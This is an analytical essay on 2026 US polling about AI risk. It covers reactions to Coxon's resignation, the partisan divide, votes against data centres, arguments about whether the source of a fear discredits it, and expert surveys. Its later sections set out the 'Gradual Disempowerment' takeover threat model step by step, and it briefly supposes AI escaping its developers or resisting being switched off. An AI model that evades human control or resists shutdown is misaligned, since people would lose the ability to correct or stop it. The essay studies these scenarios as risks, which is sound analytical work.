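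A fair comparison requires asking the same question before and after the resignation, as Quinnipiac did about AI in general. In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good*. In September it was 53%. Opinion had therefore soured in the year before March, then changed little over the six months that included the resignation.

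That makes it unlikely that Coxon's warning turned many more people against AI as a whole. It is weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, because his warning was about human extinction, not daily life. A person could read it, become convinced that AI may kill everyone within ten years, and still expect AI to be useful until then. This may be why Quinnipiac's figure was flat while YouGov described concern as rising quickly. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings.

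When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. If people were just repeating what Coxon said, one would expect them to be more worried about AI systems that nobody can control. Many may have heard a warning about AI and taken it as a warning about the people who run it, which fits the distrust explanation. They could also have been worried about both, since they were asked only to compare the two.

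Politico asked poll respondents directly about the warnings of AI company leaders. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed that AI could kill humanity, and 26% thought they were saying it to make their products look powerful. It is surprising that so many thought the leaders sincere, given that 74% of Americans distrust them. But 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least one adult in eight must have seen a real risk without accepting that the leaders were sincere. Those people may have believed somebody else, such as Coxon, or reached the conclusion in some other way. Politico could check in its existing data whether people who dismiss the warnings as marketing are less afraid.

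Even with perfect polls, it would be hard to attribute a change in opinion that month to the resignation alone. Within days of it, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown and Trump was calling the danger a hoax. A panel survey could help if it had asked about extinction in August and also recorded who had heard of Coxon by the end of September.

### Why liberals became more afraid and conservatives didn't

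In YouGov's polls, the longest comparison that uses the same question, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. With only two dates, we can't tell how much of the liberals' rise followed Coxon's resignation, or whether conservatives became less worried in 2024 and then more worried again, as the public as a whole may have.

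Warnings alone don't explain the partisan split in fear of catastrophe, because Republicans and Democrats both heard them and both should have become more afraid. Fear for jobs doesn't explain it either, since it is almost equally common in the two parties. The same is true of opposition to data centres, which grew about as much among Republicans as among Democrats in the Annenberg panel, though that comparison covers only a few months of 2026.

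Party loyalty is the obvious alternative explanation, since Trump dismisses the danger and conservatives may be following him. But his "hoax" posts can't have started the split, because some gap evidently existed six months earlier. In March 2026, YouGov found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures aren't comparable with the others.

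Republicans also seem to follow Trump less closely on AI than on other subjects. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster". It found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% weren't sure. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said they cared more about safety than innovation in AI. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Republicans were also hearing different things from people they might trust, including Cruz and Musk.

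How divided Americans look depends a lot on the question. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Clearer Thinking had found no significant effect of politics on overall concern the previous October. The contrast between these results and YouGov's 53% and 29% in September doesn't show that the parties split over the summer. When nearly everyone sees at least some risk, a question about "some" risk can't reveal much disagreement, but one about "very serious" risks can. Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to give the most extreme answer about extinction, that they were "almost certain" AI could wipe everyone out, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Some of those people probably choose the strongest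 answer to any question.

A broader political explanation fits the results better than loyalty to Trump. Between 2023 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican with close allies in the AI industry. This gave liberals new reasons to distrust both the government and the companies, and gave conservatives more reason to trust them. Suppose that three years of warnings and better AI models raised concern by 9 points in both groups, and that the change of president added 10 points among liberals and removed 10 among conservatives. Concern would then have risen 19 points among liberals and fallen 1 point among conservatives, as YouGov found.

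A rise among liberals alone would produce the same numbers, so this arithmetic doesn't show that the explanation is right. Pickering and colleagues' British and Japanese data also give a reason to doubt it, because people there who trusted their government were only slightly less afraid of AI. But the explanation does account for why liberals became much more afraid, which loyalty to Trump doesn't. The warnings probably gave people a specific thing to fear, and politics then affected how many believed it.

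YouGov could test part of this fairly cheaply by repeating the full list of nine possible causes of human extinction it asked about in 2023, which included AI, nuclear weapons and world war. If liberals had become more worried about most of them, their increased worry about AI would mainly reflect a gloomier mood under a president they dislike. If they had become more worried only about AI, the warnings, or distrust of the AI industry in particular, would be a much better explanation.

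## Which worries turn into votes and demands for regulation

Far more American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction than name it as a top issue. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI in their top two.

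These figures imply that voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. Since 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it but ranked other issues higher, about 2% of voters expected it and put AI in their top two. That 2% is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, which is 5 or 6% of the remaining 73%. Rounding could move either share by a few points.

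### Why a belief may not move a vote

The 27% may not really believe it. Ticking "likely" commits them to nothing, and someone who truly expected everyone to die would surely rank that above grocery prices.

The other reading is that people do believe AI could cause a catastrophe but see nothing they can do about it. A fear affects someone's vote only if one candidate offers to do more about it than the other and the voter thinks the candidate's plan would work.

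In 2026 neither party had convinced many people that it would handle AI well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults, run by the research centre AP-NORC in late September, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) describes fatalism about AI among 18- to 34-year-olds, which also fits this reading, though people can be as fatalistic about losing a job as about extinction.

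If a low ranking for AI showed that people didn't mean what they told pollsters, that would apply to their worries about jobs as well. That spring, about 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Even if everyone who put AI in their top two issues was among them, more than nine in ten of those who expected fewer jobs left AI out of their top two. Some of them may have chosen the economy because of AI, though, while people who fear extinction rarely have another issue on the list that covers it.

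Some people answer poll questions about job loss carelessly, as they do questions about extinction. In a March 2026 poll in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding with America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. The second group should include everyone in the first.

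A pollster could test the two readings by asking people who expect extinction whether the government could prevent it. If helplessness keeps AI off their list of priorities, those who answer yes should rank it much higher than those who answer no. A better test would give people a way to act by having them choose between invented candidates, some of them randomly assigned a promise to stop companies from building AI that nobody can switch off. If the promise wins over more of the people who expect extinction than of those who don't, the belief affects their choices. Otherwise, their answer about extinction probably meant little.

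### What voters did when they had a vote

In some places, opponents of data centres could vote on them directly. CNBC counted 41 local measures on the ballot in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election website Ballotpedia, reports that voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have supported data centres or made them easier to build. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

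Some of the margins were probably large. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). But these towns are not representative of the country, because 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, by Bonatesta's breakdown, and such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. Nine of the measures were non-binding.

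Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, links the ballot results to electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links them to anger over utility costs and pollution. Opponents of data centers give pollsters much the same reasons.

A town that bans data centres avoids their noise but does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, because the developer can build in the next county and train the same AI model there. Even a voter who feared extinction most had more reason to support a ban if she also disliked the noise. The results are therefore strong evidence of how these towns feel about data centres, but we can't infer from them how a measure on loss of control would have done.

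Candidates also took up the issue. Levy wrote in August that opposition to data centres had transformed the midterm elections (*Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, 2026). *American opposition to AI grows* (Bryan Alexander, 2026) gives examples from both parties. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, ran an advertisement calling his Republican opponent the "number one fan of data centers", while she attacked him over "data centers in our backyards". In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the Senate supported a one-year moratorium.

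It is harder to show that data centres decided any of these races. When both candidates attack data centres, a voter who hates them has little reason to prefer either candidate. Data centres were already an issue in the 2025 elections, but Fortune (2025) noted afterwards that no exit polls yet showed whether people had voted with them in mind.

### Which messages persuade

Blue Rose Research, which works with Democrats, combined the results of its randomised experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

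The firm's published example opens with a prediction that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It then promises a new job for anyone who loses theirs to AI, with income protected up to $250,000, along with guaranteed health care and housing. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it. The script doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

This is good evidence that a message about AI and jobs can win people over, at least for one party and in a survey. It is weaker evidence that fear for jobs persuades them, because many people would like guaranteed health care at a billionaire's expense whatever they think of AI. The published results also don't compare messages about jobs with messages about AI and electricity bills, children or loss of control, so they don't show which worry about AI moves the most votes.

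### Who wants AI regulated or slowed down

People who want the government to act on AI don't seem to put jobs ahead of control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. Respondents didn't rate every goal this highly. Only about half did so for technological innovation, and slightly fewer for competition with China.

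Most Americans would also like AI to develop more slowly, or at least more carefully:

- In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.
- In a Wall Street Journal poll the same month, 28% wanted AI to move full speed ahead.
- Half of the voters in another September poll, reported by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, said AI was moving too fast.
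- In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

The questions differ too much to show a trend, and someone could want AI to slow down because of layoffs, extinction or homework.

Few voters would choose a ban on more powerful AI first, but most would accept one if the alternative were no regulation. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters who chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban by 66% to 21%. A ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

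The preference for caution is older than the data centre fights. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American registered voters about 18 risks, from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought the existential risks were less likely than the economic ones but worse if they happened. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more of them wanted AI to slow down. The published analysis doesn't show which of the 18 worries were associated with wanting a slower pace.

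*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to answering that, with a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI down and for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

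| Predictor | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for doing something about AI, which is some evidence that people mean it when they call AI dangerous. But perceived risk was the average of answers to four questions, and only one was about extinction. The others were about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. None mentioned jobs, though someone who expected to be laid off could easily agree that AI may harm her personally.

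All four statements about risk and all three about bans were also worded so that agreeing meant seeing more risk or supporting a ban, while one of the three about slowing AI down was worded the opposite way. If some people tend to agree with any statement, that would inflate the link between perceived risk and support for bans more than the link with support for slowing down. This could be part of why the link with bans is stronger.

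The results for trust complicate the distrust explanation. People who distrusted AI companies were more supportive of slowing AI down, but people who distrusted the government were less supportive, presumably because they didn't want the government in charge. Distrust of everyone could make a person more afraid of AI but less willing to support regulating it. In Germany, Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, and on their politics.

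The best evidence on jobs comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. People who saw AI as a risk to society were more supportive of regulation. Support did not differ significantly by occupation, even though the comparison included people outside the labour force. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that workers of all kinds may share the worry about jobs, which is possible but doesn't explain why people outside the labour force were about as supportive.

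They also ran an experiment in which people chose between invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. People chose proposals to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. This preference was about equally strong in all three areas, but it should have been strongest for AI at work if fear for jobs were the main reason for wanting regulation. Self-interest may still matter a little, since people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety.

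### Whether jobs and data centres explain the politics of AI

The more modest claim, that jobs and data centres account for most of the hostility, is largely right for votes cast on AI. But it is right because of data centres, since few of their opponents mention jobs. Saying that people voted against data centres because they dislike them explains little about their attitude to AI.

The claim does worse at explaining why people want regulation. About as many Americans care about controlling AI as about protecting workers, and demand for safety rules is no stronger for AI used in the workplace than for AI used in policing or war. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask survey respondents separately about jobs, electricity bills and extinction, then test which worry best predicts support for slowing AI down. Neither Bullock and colleagues nor Lundgren and Tallberg did this.

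The claim also fitted the first half of 2026 better than the autumn. In January, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year. AI's importance to the public then jumped after Coxon resigned. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, renewed his push for an AI "kill switch" within two days of the resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a data centre moratorium and a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The Argument's poll came three months before Coxon resigned, so its 6% may be out of date.

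Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular before it happened, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Similarly, fear of extinction could start to move votes after an AI system does serious damage, and fear for jobs could do so after a wave of layoffs. Voters in 2026 had seen much more of data centres than of serious damage or mass layoffs caused by AI.

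## Whether the source of a fear shows that it is mistaken

Even if everyone who told a pollster that AI may destroy humanity was really worried about work, AI could still destroy humanity. Whether it does depends on the goals of future AI systems and whether people can stop them, not on why respondents gave that answer.

Philosophers call concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The idea was correct, even though a daydream is a very poor reason to believe it.

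### When a belief is no evidence

People who want to dismiss the public's fear have a better argument than this. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates it with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who took the pill would believe he lost whoever had won, so her belief is no evidence about the battle. If she finds out that she took it, she should stop being sure unless she can find other evidence, such as a history book, but the discovery gives her no reason to think that Napoleon won.

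Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that challenges a belief by explaining where it came from, and the same reasoning applies to polls. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, then learns that most of the public fears one. If the public were 90% likely to be this afraid of a dangerous technology and 30% likely to be this afraid of a safe one, she should raise her estimate to 25%. If layoffs would make people equally afraid in both cases, she should stay at 10%, because the poll gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate.

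Even if the jobs explanation were true, public fear might still be slightly informative. An AI too weak to do anyone's work wouldn't cause layoffs or be able to take control of anything, so widespread fear for jobs is some sign that AI is becoming more capable. However, an obedient AI could cause the same layoffs as a disobedient one, so fear for jobs can't help answer the harder question of whether capable systems will pursue goals that nobody intended.

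Discarding the polls as evidence would only slightly weaken the case for worrying about losing control of AI. That case never depended on public opinion, and the number of people who are afraid doesn't determine whether it is right.

### Motives on both sides

The same test applies to people who aren't afraid of AI. Technology investors such as Andreessen have a reason to call AI safe whether or not it is. People who enjoy using chatbots every day would rather not hear that AI is dangerous. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and found that those who worked for companies were more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

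People who warn about AI have motives too, as Andreessen pointed out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that financial interests bias so much of the debate that the disagreement is unlikely to go away. If people on both sides would say the same things whatever the facts were, their statements are not evidence either way. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before hearing them should still put it at 10% afterwards.

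To break the tie, she needs to find people who would have believed something else if the facts had been different. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives an example. The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals wanted a delay because the forecast was below freezing and cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The company's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members.

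Both sides had motives. NASA wanted to launch on time, and engineers don't want to be responsible for a disaster. But the engineers would have had much less reason to object on a warm morning, while NASA's wish to keep to its schedule had nothing to do with the weather. An outsider who knew nothing about seals could have used this difference to decide whom to believe.

With AI, outsiders have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether people have changed their minds against their own interests. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions, though he was thinking more of malicious people than of superintelligent AI.

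Some people in the industry give very high estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. A wish to profit from AI is unlikely to explain such high estimates, unless they are meant as advertising. But Anthropic's head of alignment science says only that the risk over the next decade is above 10%. The three men's different assumptions explain part of the gap, but it is still hard to believe that they are all reading the same evidence accurately.

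Price argues that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The strength of this answer depends on what specialists think and how reliable their estimates are.

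### What specialists expect

We can infer little about why specialists worry from the public's motives. AI researchers know far more about the technology than most poll respondents, their careers depend on it, and most of them like it. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey.

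The largest survey on extreme outcomes is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025. In 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked the researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

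The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and 38% of researchers gave it at least a 10% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

Dislike of AI doesn't explain these answers. Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

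In the same survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Since 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, roughly one researcher in eight or more must think both that much of the worry about AI comes from misunderstanding and that there is a real chance of disaster.

The exact numbers are less reliable. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers may be less easily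 swayed by wording, but only about 10% of those in the survey had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Their answers also predate the models of 2026.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control 4.0%, and jobs 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that existential risk gets too much attention in public debate. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably worry more about misinformation that is already spreading, so the two surveys are consistent.

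People who work at the leading companies also seem to expect more dramatic change than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may believe in explosive growth because it would make their employer's work more important, or because they see the newest models first. Their motives alone don't show which explanation is right. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed, so their views may not be representative.

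### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Another popular argument is about the effects of the fear, not its source. Critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
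2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Attention also isn't fixed, because worry about one danger can make people more alert to others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, for instance when work to remove bias from training data does nothing about existential risk.

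Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a motive to reach this conclusion. A bigger weakness is that much of the evidence is individual examples. A governor who signs one bill on deepfakes might have signed three if nobody had been talking about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea better, with experiments, and found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. In November 2026, two months after Coxon's warning, voters also backed limits on data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them.

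Even if the distraction argument were sound, it wouldn't show that AI is safe, because a warning can distract people from other matters and still be correct.

### How losing work could mean losing control

Swoboda and colleagues quote Blake Richards and other sceptics, who argue that a superintelligent AI would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres. They add that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to stop before building one. But if people are safe because AI depends on their work, automating that work is dangerous.

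Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this danger the centre of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument doesn't require any AI to rebel:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without their work.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost every job, including making decisions. Organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
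3. Money stops flowing to workers, whose pay has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. People can then buy less, so companies have less reason to produce what people want, and strikes no longer work.
4. Governments that get most of their money by taxing AI profits no longer depend on their citizens, and have little reason to represent them.
5. These losses reinforce each other. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
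6. Eventually people can no longer obtain resources or affect decisions, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

A healthy labour market wouldn't be very reassuring, because in one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. A basic income might not be enough either, because by their argument people could live comfortably on government payments and still lose their influence once the government no longer needed them. That could happen even in a world run like Denmark, where Chiang thought people would worry much less about technology.

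Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens now are skilled professionals, who may organise better than those workers did, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a permanent worldwide loss of control less likely.

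This is a good objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power without resisting, though it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while AI still can't replace most people, but that is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

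One can also doubt that institutions look after only the people they need. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that working people pay for those pensions and expect to receive them later, so the example doesn't show what would happen in a country where nobody's work was needed.

### Worries that surveys treat as rivals

People who accept the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* fear both job losses and a catastrophe, and they expect the catastrophe because of the job losses. A researcher who notices both fears might conclude that these people are expressing money worries in apocalyptic language. A researcher who holds fear of job losses constant would be controlling for their reason for expecting a catastrophe.

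Surveys of specialists can have the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted worries about jobs, "disempowerment" and existential risk into separate categories, although a single answer could be placed in up to three categories. Grace and colleagues came closer to combining these worries. They asked about a future in which "near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless", and 47% of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes further by including the replacement of human labour as a step in its model of gradual loss of control.

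In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks over the next five years. Even if governments and companies take practical precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% both for dangerous AI capabilities and for inequality and unemployment. However, a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than human extinction.

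Probably few people have reasoned that job losses could lead to loss of control, since the argument is fairly new and not widely known. A pollster could check this by asking people who expect AI to take control how they think it would happen. The answer options should include both AI escaping from its developers and AI doing so much of the work that nobody needs people any more.

If many people chose that answer, tracing their fear to worry about jobs would do little to show that it is mistaken. An obedient AI could take away people's influence by doing their work. This danger would grow as AI replaced more workers, and fear for jobs would tend to grow too. The fear would therefore be some evidence of this danger, though not of the danger that an AI would disobey.
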